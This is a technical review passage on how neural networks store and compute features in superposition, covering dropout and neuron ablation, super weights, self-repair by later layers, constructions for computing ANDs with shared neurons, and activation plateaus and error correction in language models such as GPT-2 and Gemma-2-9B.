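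Bricken and colleagues measured how many neurons each input activates, while Lecomte and colleagues measured how many features each neuron represents. A neuron that fires only for dice and poetry represents two features but is off for nearly every input, so a code can be both sparse and polysemantic. Concentrating each feature on fewer neurons does not by itself limit how many features share a neuron.

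A hidden ReLU rules out the kind of sharing in Lecomte and colleagues' model, because a neuron that cannot output negative numbers cannot represent two features with opposite signs. But, as *Incidental polysemanticity* notes, two features that never occur in the same context could still share a neuron harmlessly. Bricken and colleagues suggest that training with noise might reduce polysemanticity. Their evidence is that neurons become sparse and specialised, which does not show how many features each neuron represents.

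### Dropout and redundancy

Dropout is a training method that sets the outputs of randomly chosen neurons to zero at each step. In the earlier four-neuron example, deleting neurons caused the same average squared error in a localised code and its rotated version. Dropout therefore does not favour spreading features across neurons when a layer has no spare capacity, but it does favour redundancy when there is capacity for it.

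Suppose that dropout deletes each neuron with probability *q*, and that *r* neurons each carry the full value of a feature whose average is 0. With the best linear readout, the expected squared error, as a share of the feature's variance, is

*q*/(*q* + *r*(1 − *q*)).

At *q* = 0.5 the error is 1/2 with one neuron, 1/3 with two and 1/4 with three. The first neuron reduces the error by 1/2, the second by 1/6 and the third by 1/12. If features A and B have equal variances, a second neuron for A is therefore worth more than a first neuron for B only if A is more than three times as important as B. At *q* = 0.1, A has to be more than 19 times as important.

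Dropout can reduce the number of features a layer stores. Consider four features with importances of 10, 4, 1 and 1 in a layer of four neurons, each able to serve only one feature. With no dropout, or with 10% dropout, the best allocation stores all four features. With 50% dropout, the best allocation gives three neurons to the most important feature and one to the next, and leaves out the other two. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout lowers the effective number of features in trained networks, which is consistent with this account.

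Larger activations make fixed-strength noise relatively smaller, but they do not protect against dropout, because dropout removes a neuron's whole output however large that output is.

### Deleting neurons from image classifiers

Researchers have also deleted neurons after training to find out how much networks depend on them. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) deleted increasing numbers of neurons from image classifiers. They trained some networks on correct labels and others on partly random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. The more random the labels, the faster accuracy fell as the researchers deleted neurons. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 data, the five that generalised best withstood deletion better than the five that generalised worst.

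Dropout during training protected the networks against neuron deletion only up to roughly the fraction of neurons dropped in training. Morcos and colleagues also found that a neuron's selectivity, meaning how much more it responds to one class of images than to others, was a poor predictor of how much deleting it reduced overall accuracy.

In reply, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that deleting a single selective neuron could substantially reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. With 1,000 equally common classes, a deletion that lowers accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points and leaves the others unchanged lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points.

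Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity during training instead of deleting neurons afterwards. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering test accuracy. So although Zhou and colleagues' networks used selective neurons for particular classes, a network can learn to classify about as well with far less selective ones.

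In language models, even damage to a single class can be hard to interpret because the same neurons respond to several classes. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations for each class in several datasets. The selections for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% expected for random selections of the same size. Some of the excess could come from neurons that are highly active on any text, so the overlap does not prove that each shared neuron represents both sentiments.

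### Single weights that wreck a language model

Language models can usually lose many weights without failing. *PIP* (2025) describes a method for choosing which parts of a model to remove. Removing 12.5% of OPT-6.7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, raised its perplexity from 13.2 to 15.6. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.

A few weights are far more important than the rest. Yu and colleagues identified individual "super weights" whose removal increases perplexity by orders of magnitude. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test by setting between one and six of these weights to zero in each of five models. They also measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions on which guessing gives about 25%.

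| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09, 47,951 | 60.6%, 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59, 42,024 | 73.3%, 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48, 3,543 | 81.9%, 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08, infinite | 80.3%, 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44, infinite | 80.8%, 25.1% |

The measure used affects how serious the damage appears. OLMo-7B could no longer predict text but still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a model can still choose the least unlikely of four fixed answers after damage that ruins its ability to generate text freely.

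In five other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, removing the two largest weights from the relevant layers had almost no effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon does not occur in all language models. But Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for spikes in activations, whereas this test selected weights by size. The result shows that large weights need not be critical, but the five models could still have super weights among their other weights.

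Super weights are weak evidence for a localised code of features. Subramanian and colleagues found that the same nine weights in OLMo-1B produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 text samples they tried. A value that is nearly the same for every input carries little information about any particular input, even if later layers depend on it heavily. Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied the extreme activations that Yu and colleagues traced to super weights. Setting a few of these activations to zero destroyed a model's performance, but fixing them at their average values had almost no effect, so the model hardly used their variation around the average.

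Weights that are critical to a trained model can also be poor choices for further training. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 top-ranked super weights in OLMo-1B, ARC-Easy accuracy fell from 60.65% to 26.3%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised it to 64.18%, although they ran this comparison only once.

They also tested whether fine-tuning creates its own critical positions, using LoRA, which adjusts whole weight matrices through a small number of parameters. They found the 1,000 positions that LoRA had changed most, then trained again with those positions frozen. OLMo-1B's average accuracy was 62.77% with freezing and 62.72% without. This shows that training can find another solution when it cannot change those positions. Deleting the changes from a finished model would be a different test, because the model could not adapt.

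### Compensation by later layers

A model can also compensate for a deletion without further training. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) disabled individual attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, in a 7-billion-parameter language model. When one was disabled, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. Late layers that normally reduced the score of the most likely next word also reduced it less. The model was trained without dropout, so compensation does not require training with missing neurons.

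Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation in several model families after deleting individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between texts and sometimes exceeded the deleted head's original effect.

Part of the recovery after a head was deleted came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If deleting a head reduces that size from 10 to 9, normalisation makes every remaining contribution about 11% larger. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. It does not require another part of the model to hold a copy of what the head contributed.

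Compensation makes a deleted part appear less important than it was. Suppose a head raises the score of the correct word by 2, and later layers restore 1.5 when the head is missing. Deleting the head then lowers the score by only 0.5. Holding the later layers at their original activations would show the full direct effect of 2, but 0.5 is still the right measure of how well the model tolerates the loss.

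### What deletion shows about how local a code is

If deleting one neuron removes one feature and leaves the others intact, that feature depends on the neuron but may not be represented by that neuron alone. For example, if a feature is active only when two neurons both fire, deleting either neuron removes it.

Small damage from deleting a neuron is just as ambiguous, because the feature may be spread over many neurons, an intact copy may exist, or later layers may have compensated. Deleting several neurons together can distinguish some of these cases. If two neurons hold copies of a feature and the readout takes the larger output, deleting one has no effect but deleting both removes the feature. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs of neurons, so researchers need some idea of where the copies are.

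The effect of deleting a neuron also depends on the value that replaces its output. If a neuron normally outputs between 9 and 11, setting it to zero removes the information in that variation and also gives later layers a value they have never received. Fixing the output at 10 removes the same information without the large shift. But Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at their average outputs reduced their image classifiers' performance more than setting the outputs to zero did. Even an average value can create a combination of outputs that later layers have never received, because the other neurons still vary with the input.

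## How a network can correct interference as it computes

In a deep network, later layers compute new features from earlier ones, so interference that would be harmless in a single readout can grow from layer to layer.

Suppose a neuron computes whether a text is both French and a question as ReLU(*f*₁ + *f*₃ − 1), where each feature is either 0 or 1. The output should be 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. If interference adds 0.05 to each reading, the output is 1.1 when both are present and 0.1 when only one is, so the error doubles. If later layers combine features in the same way, the error can reach 0.4 after three layers and 0.8 after four. Errors with random signs grow more slowly, by a factor of about √2 per layer, but each superposed layer also adds interference of its own.

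For this reason, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, require every reading to be within *ε* of the correct value, 0 or 1, and not merely separable by a threshold. In their example, two numbers range from −1 to 1, and each feature is present when its number is positive. A threshold at zero separates present from absent perfectly for each feature, but some inputs lie arbitrarily close to it. A ReLU layer's output changes gradually with its input, so it cannot be near 1 whenever both features are present and near 0 otherwise. Hänni and colleagues also claim that no layer can make this combined feature separable by a threshold, but their example does not establish this, because three ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of the two numbers, which is positive exactly when both are.

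### Computing many ANDs with shared neurons

The AND of two features is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Computing it for every pair among 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons with one neuron per pair. Hänni and colleagues show that far fewer are enough when at most *k* features are active at once.

In this construction, each neuron receives each feature with probability *p*, always with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. Its output is therefore the number of active features it receives minus one, or zero if it receives none. To read the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of all the neurons that receive both.

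For example, with 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and *p* = 0.05, about 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 neurons receive any given pair of features. With three features active, the readings for a pair with 25 neurons are as follows.

| Active features in the pair | Correct value | Average reading | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| One | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Both | 1 | 1.05 | 0.04 |

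The errors arise because some of the 25 neurons also receive another active feature. Averaging reduces these errors because few of the neurons receive the same additional feature. A larger *p* provides more neurons to average over, but also exposes each neuron to more irrelevant features.

Hänni and colleagues set *p* to log²*d*/√*m* and prove that a width of order log⁸*d*/*ε*² is enough for a fixed *k*. This width grows more slowly than any power of the number of features, *d*, but is small compared with *d* only in enormous networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸*d* is about 25 billion when *d* is a million.

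If the input features are themselves in superposition, the layer has to read them before combining them. Each neuron then adds up the interference from many readings, so the required width grows as a power of *d*. Hänni and colleagues give this width as about *d*^(2/3) in their abstract and √*d* in their theorem, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A wide enough layer with random Gaussian weights provably makes every AND readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√*m*. Finding a combined feature with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, because a probe might also have found it before training.

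### A layer that rounds errors away

To keep errors from growing, Hänni and colleagues alternate the computing layers with correction layers. A correction layer reads every feature along its direction and writes it into a new code, in which each feature adds +1 or −1 to a random set of about √(*m*/*k*) neurons. With perfect readings, every neuron would receive a whole number. The layer therefore rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase whose first step is

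step(*x*) = 3 ReLU(*x* − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(*x* − 2/3).

This function is 0 up to *x* = 1/3, rises to 1 at *x* = 2/3 and stays there. Four such steps, made from eight ReLUs, form the whole staircase. An error smaller than 1/3 in a neuron's value disappears completely.

Rounding fails if the interference reaching a neuron exceeds 1/3. It also fails if so many active features share a neuron that the correct sum lies outside the staircase. The second problem is rare because each feature uses only a small fraction of the neurons.

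The new code is also in superposition, so reading it produces fresh interference of order √(*k*/*m*). A correction layer can reduce the error only to about this level, but this stops the error from growing with depth if the incoming error is small enough to round away.

This condition is hard to meet because each neuron adds up the errors in about *d*/√(*mk*) readings. Consider 10,000 neurons and 20,000 features, of which four are active. Interference in a reading is usually about 0.02, and each neuron combines about 100 readings, so its typical error is √100 × 0.02 = 0.2. About 10% of the neurons would then have an error above 1/3, even without errors from earlier layers. With a million neurons and two million features, the typical error falls to 0.06 and almost no neuron exceeds the limit. In general, the number of features can grow roughly as *m*^1.5.

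Hänni and colleagues combine these parts into networks that imitate deep logical circuits. For a circuit with *n* features per layer, at most *k* of them active, the network is about *n*^(2/3)*k*² wide, ignoring logarithmic factors, and twice as deep as the circuit. It gives the correct output on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

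### Limits on how much a layer can compute

Although a layer can store exponentially many sparse features, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that it cannot compute arbitrary functions of that many. They do this by counting how many different tasks a network's parameters can specify.

Consider a network architecture that has to compute any chosen list of *d*′ ANDs, with the parameters determining which AND appears at which output. The same ANDs can appear in *d*′! orders, and each order requires different parameters. Specifying one therefore takes log₂(*d*′!) bits, which is of order *d*′ log *d*′. A fixed number of layers with *m* neurons each has on the order of *m*² weights. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, *m* must be at least of order

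√(*d*′ log *d*′).

For a million ANDs, specifying the order alone takes about 18.5 million bits, so a network with a single square weight matrix and 8 bits per weight would need at least 1,520 neurons. By contrast, storing *d*′ features with a fixed number active needs a width of only order log *d*′. The bound on computation also means that *m* neurons can compute at most on the order of *m*²/log *m* ANDs. Adler and Shavit extend the proof to networks that make some mistakes. They conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network can compute, and that a model can be compressed only so far without losing abilities.

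The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in the family. Shi and colleagues point out that a network for one particular task can be smaller. Hänni and colleagues' construction for all pairs uses fewer neurons without contradicting the limit, because its task is fixed and its parameters do not have to encode a choice of pairs or their order.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit, with a width of order √*d*′ log *d*′ and a fixed number of layers. Thresholding makes the outputs exactly correct, so many such networks can be chained without accumulating errors. The basic construction allows only two active features. Allowing *k* active features multiplies the network's size by a factor of order *k*2^*k* log *d*, where *k*2^*k* is 10,240 for ten active features.

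### Codes over small sets of neurons

In the part of this construction that handles inputs needed by few outputs, each AND has a small set of neurons, and both of its inputs connect to every neuron in the set. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) calls this feature channel coding. Every neuron in the set computes the same AND, for example as ReLU(*x*₃ + *x*₆ − 1). Sets for different ANDs can overlap, which adds noise, but larger sets reduce the influence of any one shared neuron.

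Such codes lie between localised and fully distributed ones. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, each feature adds equally to all the neurons it uses, and each feature in the intermediate code uses 20 neurons chosen at random.

| Code | Neurons per feature | Effect of losing one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Localised | 1 | The feature on that neuron disappears |
| Small sets | 20 | About 2% of features lose 5% of their signal |
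| Fully distributed | 1,000 | Every feature loses 0.1% of its signal |

Using a small set of neurons for each feature also limits interference. When ten features are active, about 17 of the 20 neurons that represent any one of them carry no other active feature, so a later layer that responds to the majority of the set can ignore the other three. In the fully distributed code, every neuron carries all ten active features.

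Adler and colleagues found these codes in small networks trained by gradient descent. One network had 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, and was trained to detect whether at least one of eight pairs of inputs was fully active. For the pair *x*₃ and *x*₁₁, it learned positive weights from both inputs to the same six neurons. Four different pairs shared one of these neurons. The inputs *x*₃ and *x*₄, which did not form a pair, both had positive weights to only two neurons, so activating both inputs gave a much weaker signal. Another neuron, with a negative output weight, cancelled much of that signal.

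The network could have used a separate neuron for each pair. Adler and colleagues suggest that it learned overlapping sets instead because many more solutions have them, so training is more likely to end at one of these. They have not proved this explanation, which resembles the earlier account of incidental polysemanticity.

The codes were regular enough for the researchers to reconstruct the task from the weights alone. They matched each input with the other input whose weights had the most similar absolute values. Given enough training data, this almost always identified every pair.

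With 32 inputs and combinations of four variables, networks with hidden layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons began to make errors on the training data when the number of combinations reached the number of hidden neurons. Adler and colleagues attribute this to a lack of room for suitable codes and found no sign of an alternative strategy. The theoretical limit of order *m*²/log *m*, which might suggest a much later breakdown, does not predict where such small networks should fail, because it concerns a different task and ignores constant factors.

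### A dense solution to the AND problem

Training can also lead to a fully distributed solution. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, the problem Hänni and colleagues had studied. The main experiments used 100 inputs, exactly three of them active, and 1,000 neurons with a trained linear readout. The inputs were not in superposition, so the difficulty was computing 4,950 ANDs with only 1,000 neurons.

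Each learned weight took one of two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the connections and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs received which value. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to the signs of their weights for those inputs. Newgas illustrates the mechanism with a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs.

| Neuron group | Output with neither input active | Only the first active | Only the second active | Both active |
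|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both weights positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁: only the first weight positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂: only the second weight positive | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C: both weights negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND of the two inputs. Other active inputs disturb individual neurons, but the readout averages over every neuron in each group. A readout that combines the groups differently can compute other logical functions of the two inputs from the same activations.

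Every neuron contributes to each AND in the dense solution, while only a few do in the sparse construction. Newgas's approximate calculation gives an error variance proportional to *k*²/*m* for the dense solution and of order *k*/(√*m* log²*d*) for the sparse construction, so the dense solution is better when *k* is small compared with √*m*/log²*d*. The experiment is a weak test of this comparison because the networks were too small for the sparse construction to be sparse. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the construction's formula gives *p* = 0.67.

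Even with a neuron available for every pair, training did not produce the localised solution. Newgas's networks used weight decay, which favours many small weights over a few large ones. The dense solution also depended on the inputs being sparse. When about ten inputs were active, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as returning 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

### Fifty neurons and one hundred features

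It can be hard to tell from a network's loss whether it has learned to compute in superposition. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features, which could be positive or negative. It achieved a lower loss than a network that computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. They took this as evidence that their network computed more functions than it had neurons.

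Bhagat and colleagues objected that the network had an easier way to reduce its loss. As Shi and colleagues explain, the inputs were embedded along random, slightly overlapping directions, and a residual connection carried them around the hidden layer to the output. Together these made the task equivalent to fitting

*y* = ReLU(*f*) + *Mf*,

where the matrix *M* contains the overlaps between the embedding directions. The network could therefore gain by fitting part of the linear term *Mf*. When Bhagat and colleagues set *M* to zero, the advantage disappeared, even if they started from a network that already had it. The advantage was largest when the entries of *M* had a typical size of about 0.03, which matches the overlap of random directions in the 1,000-dimensional embedding.

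The objection is strong because removing the supposed cause also removed the advantage. But Shi and colleagues note that the curves came from single runs without error bars, and that a hand-built network using the linear term did not fully match the trained network's loss.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With the usual L² loss, which averages squared errors, the network still learned only half of the 100 features. With L⁴ loss, which averages the fourth powers of the errors, it computed all of them about equally well.

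The change matters because a higher power penalises large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can have either an error of 1 on 50 features and none on the other 50, or an error of 0.8 on all 100. The squared errors total 50 in the first case and 64 in the second, which favours ignoring half the features. The fourth powers total 50 and about 41, which favours sharing. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, led to sharing.

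The L⁴ network learned to represent each feature with a small set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The researchers took the activation values produced by one feature and placed them on the neurons of another feature that used the same number of neurons. The strongest output was always the second feature, so the choice of neurons identifies the feature.

Three numbers described most of the mechanism: one weight for neurons in a feature's set, one for all other neurons, and an overall scale for the readout. A network rebuilt from these numbers and the learned sets had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with 28 times for ignoring half the features. Hand-designed sets worked as well as the learned ones if their overlaps were small, but when the researchers did not minimise the overlaps, the loss rose to between 1.7 and 2 times the trained network's.

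This is much better evidence of computation in superposition than the original result, because it identifies the code and shows that the code produces the outputs. However, the network only limits the error from interference and does not correct the interference itself. It makes all its outputs too small, at about 0.81 of the correct slope according to Shi and colleagues. This reduces the signal that leaks into the many inactive features but makes the outputs for the active ones less accurate.

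Borobia and colleagues found that the loss had a similar effect in 400 small networks. After L⁴ training, the best linear readout had almost the minimum possible interference, compared with 19 to 32 times the minimum after L² training. L² loss can still produce superposition, as it did in the toy model that only stored features. Language models are trained to predict text rather than to reproduce feature values, so neither result shows directly what they learn.

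### What correction predicts about perturbations

Hänni and colleagues predict that a network with error correction will respond nonlinearly when its activations move along particular directions. In their correction layer, for example, a perturbation of length *t* along the direction of an absent feature adds *t* or −*t* to every neuron in that feature's set. Rounding removes the change if *t* is below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the output rises three times as fast as the perturbation, and above 2/3 the feature is fully present. Weakening an active feature from 1 to 0.7 has no effect, but weakening it to 0.3 removes it.

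A perturbation in a random direction affects every feature slightly. In the layer with a million neurons and two million features, a random perturbation of length 1 changes each reading by about 0.001 and each neuron's value by about 0.03. Rounding removes nearly all of this change, but a perturbation of the same length along a feature direction switches that feature on.

If a network uses feature-specific correction, we should therefore see an activation plateau in every direction, but the plateau should be much shorter along feature directions and end in a steep change. A plateau alone is weaker evidence, because any computation that flattens small differences could produce one, so Hänni and colleagues describe the plateaus reported in GPT-2 as only weak evidence of error correction.

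The prediction is also less clear for graded features, because rounding would erase the differences between their values. A layer could instead set small readings to zero and leave larger ones unchanged, a function that Hänni and colleagues suggest for sparse autoencoders. This would remove interference from the readings of absent features but not from those of active ones. The network would then have a plateau around zero for each graded feature and respond in proportion to changes in the feature once it was active.

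## How language models respond when their activations are perturbed

Researchers look for activation plateaus in a language model by replacing one activation vector with a slightly altered one and running the remaining layers. They usually alter the residual stream at an early layer and at the last position in the text, where the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). They then measure how much this changes a late layer's activations or the predicted probabilities.

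Many of these experiments rotate the activation vector. If *a* is the original activation and *d* is a chosen direction, rotating by an angle *α* gives

*a*(*α*) = cos *α* × *a* + sin *α* × |*a*| × *u*,

where *u* is the part of *d* at right angles to *a*, rescaled to length 1. For example, rotating (10, 0) by 30 degrees towards (0, 1) gives (8.66, 5). The vector has moved by 5.2, about half its length, but its length is still 10.

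Experimenters keep the length of the residual stream vector fixed because most transformer layers rescale their input before processing it. A layer's computation therefore depends far more on the vector's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), rotating part of the residual stream disrupted a model's output far more than shrinking that part did.

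A plateau can be an artefact of the output measure. One common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives two possible next words a probability of 50% each, and a perturbation raises the score of one relative to the other. Raising it by 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.03, raising it by 1 gives 0.12 and raising it by 2 gives 0.43. The curve starts almost flat even though nothing has corrected the perturbation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found a plateau-like KL curve even when they perturbed activations just before the output, where no layers remained to correct the perturbation. They therefore relied mainly on the distance between final-layer activations.

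### Plateaus and stable regions

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reported the plateaus that Hänni and colleagues regard as only weak evidence of error correction. In GPT-2 small, rotating a real activation in a random direction barely changed the predicted probabilities until the angle reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by 68% of its length. The same perturbations produced no plateau around artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution. Measuring the change with KL divergence flattens the start of the curve for both real and artificial activations, so the choice of measure cannot explain this difference.

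A commenter on the report argued that plateaus do not require superposition. Many slightly different texts should lead to the same prediction, so any model that predicts well has to be insensitive to small variations around the activations that real texts produce. Heimersheim accepted that superposition was not the only possible explanation, but still thought that explaining the results required some form of error correction in the model.

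In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved a model's activation in a straight line from its value for one prompt to its value for another. When two prompts differed only in their last word ("very" in the first and "in" in the second), the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed close to its value for the first prompt, jumped, and then stayed close to its value for the second. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions, and that prompts with similar meanings tend to share one. Their curves show each change as a share of the total difference between the two outputs, so a steady curve does not imply a large change.

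Hundreds or thousands of the gates in a single layer switched sign along a path that seemed to cross only one boundary between regions, so the boundaries do not simply mark where an individual neuron switches on.

Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. In untrained models the output changed almost linearly, so the transformer architecture alone does not produce plateaus. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. Later experiments did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so that exception may depend on the model version or the method.

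### Sensitive directions and a better baseline

Error correction also predicts that a model's output should be more sensitive to perturbations along feature directions than along others. Heimersheim and Mendel had no list of GPT-2's features, so they used the direction from one real activation to another, which should combine a few hundred features. Moving in this direction changed the output sooner than moving towards an artificial activation with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They suggested that the real direction concentrated the perturbation on fewer features, which reached the correction threshold sooner.

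Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether activations built from the directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would have the same effect. They replaced the SAE directions active on a real text with others. In one version they chose the replacements at random, in another they matched how often each direction is active, and in a third they also matched each direction's angle to the strongest one. They then moved real activations towards these synthetic ones and recorded where the output changed fastest.

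| Target | Average distance moved | Average share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| SAE directions, frequency and angles matched | 21.7 | 56% |
| SAE directions, frequency matched | 24.9 | 57% |
| SAE directions, random | 25.7 | 55% |
| Artificial activation, mean and covariance matched | 26.2 | 65% |

The three versions of synthetic activations are nearly the same when distance is measured as a share of the way to the target. In absolute distance, matching the angles appears to make synthetic activations much more realistic, but it also places the targets closer to the starting point. Giglemiani and colleagues got a clearer result from a second test, in which they started from the synthetic activations instead of moving towards them. The plateaus were weaker than those around real activations, even in the version with matched angles. A real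 activation therefore seems to have some structure that an arbitrary sum of SAE directions lacks.

The sensitivity comparisons were flawed because a step from the original activation towards a target adds some of the target but also subtracts some of the original. The subtraction weakens features that are already active, which can change the output whatever the target is. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore tried directions that do not involve the original activation.

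| Direction | How they constructed it | Subtracts the original activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | All directions equally likely | No |
| Real difference | Another real activation minus the original | Yes |
| Artificial difference | A covariance-matched artificial activation minus the original | Yes |
| Real mixture | One other real activation minus another | No |
| Artificial mixture | One covariance-matched artificial activation minus another | No |

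The real difference had a larger effect than the artificial difference, as in the earlier experiment, but the real and artificial mixtures had nearly the same effect. Subtracting the starting activation therefore probably caused most of the gap between the differences, even though both were computed that way. Heimersheim later added a note to the 2024 report saying he was less confident in its sensitive-directions result. The subtraction does not affect the plateau comparison, which applied the same random perturbations to real and artificial activations.

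The new baseline also weakened a claim about SAEs by Wes Gurnee. When he replaced GPT-2's residual-stream activations with their SAE reconstructions, the predicted probabilities changed 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as when he used random points equally far from the original activations, which suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If most of the variation lay in 50 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, an isotropic perturbation like these random points would put only about 6.5% of its squared length in those 50 dimensions.

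Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's measurement, but found that perturbations along the mixture directions generally had effects much closer to those of the SAE errors. The effects were almost equal at layer 6, though the similarity varied considerably between layers. Most of the apparent abnormality therefore came from comparing SAE errors with perturbations that GPT-2 hardly responds to.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested individual SAE directions that were inactive on the text. All of them had larger effects than isotropic directions, but only those from some SAEs had larger effects than the artificial mixture. Directions from SAEs that use fewer directions per input had larger effects. Training an SAE to preserve the model's predictions did not increase the effects of its directions, although Lee and Heimersheim had expected it to.

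### Where plateaus arise

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced plateaus through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. They moved an early activation gradually from its value for one prompt to its value for another, and measured how close each later layer's activation was to its value for each prompt. The plateaus became flatter and the boundary between them steeper with each layer. This change depended mostly on the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement, although early layers had a stronger effect than late ones.

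Small effects can compound across layers to produce a sharp boundary. Suppose that an activation lies a fraction *t* of the way between the activations for two prompts, and each layer changes *t* to 3*t*² − 2*t*³. An activation that starts 30% of the way along moves to 22% after one layer, 12% after two and 4% after three. One that starts at 70% reaches 96% after three layers. Only activations that start close to the midpoint remain well between the two prompts, so the final position changes almost like a step function as the starting position varies.

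To find the source of the effect, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the outputs of either the attention blocks or the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) at their averages along the path. MLPs are the parts of a transformer that process each position separately using layers of neurons. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, while freezing the MLPs eliminated the plateaus. MLP outputs were also most sensitive to changes in input at the boundary between plateaus.

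A version of GPT-2 Large with a linear operation in place of LayerNorm, the rescaling before each layer, had almost identical plateaus, which suggests that LayerNorm doesn't cause them. But its developers made it by further training an ordinary GPT-2, so a model trained from scratch without LayerNorm could still behave differently.

### Mixtures of two candidate features

A model can be sensitive to a direction for reasons unrelated to features, as the baseline dispute showed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, therefore compared pairs of directions with mixtures of each pair. If a network corrects disturbances that do not look like features, a mixture of two features should need to be larger than either feature alone to change the output.

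In their main experiments they rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. The rotation scales the original activation by the same factor, cos *α*, whichever direction they choose. For each direction they took the median response over 30 short web texts, then found the angle at which the response reached half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses. They call this the plateau-breaking angle, although it marks a point on the rise after the plateau rather than the plateau's exact edge.

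To make a mixture, they first adjusted the two directions to be at right angles to the original activation and to each other. Let *x* and *y* be the sizes of a mixture's two components, each as a fraction of the amount that reaches the threshold on its own. Across different mixtures, the points at which the response reached the threshold closely followed the curve

*x*^*p* + *y*^*p* = 1.

The exponent *p* describes how the two components combine. At *p* = 2 the curve is a circle, so only the total length of the perturbation matters. As *p* grows, the curve approaches a square, where one component must reach the threshold by itself.

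To reach the threshold, a perturbation that mixes the two directions equally must be 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as long as one along either direction alone. This factor is 1 at *p* = 2, about 1.05 at *p* = 2.3 and 1.12 at *p* = 3, and it approaches 1.41 as *p* increases and the threshold contour approaches a square. If each direction reaches the threshold at 30 degrees, an equal mixture with *p* = 2.3 reaches it at about 31.5 degrees.

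#### Why *p* = 2 cannot favour every feature

The curve comes from a model of how the output responds to any perturbation *v*:

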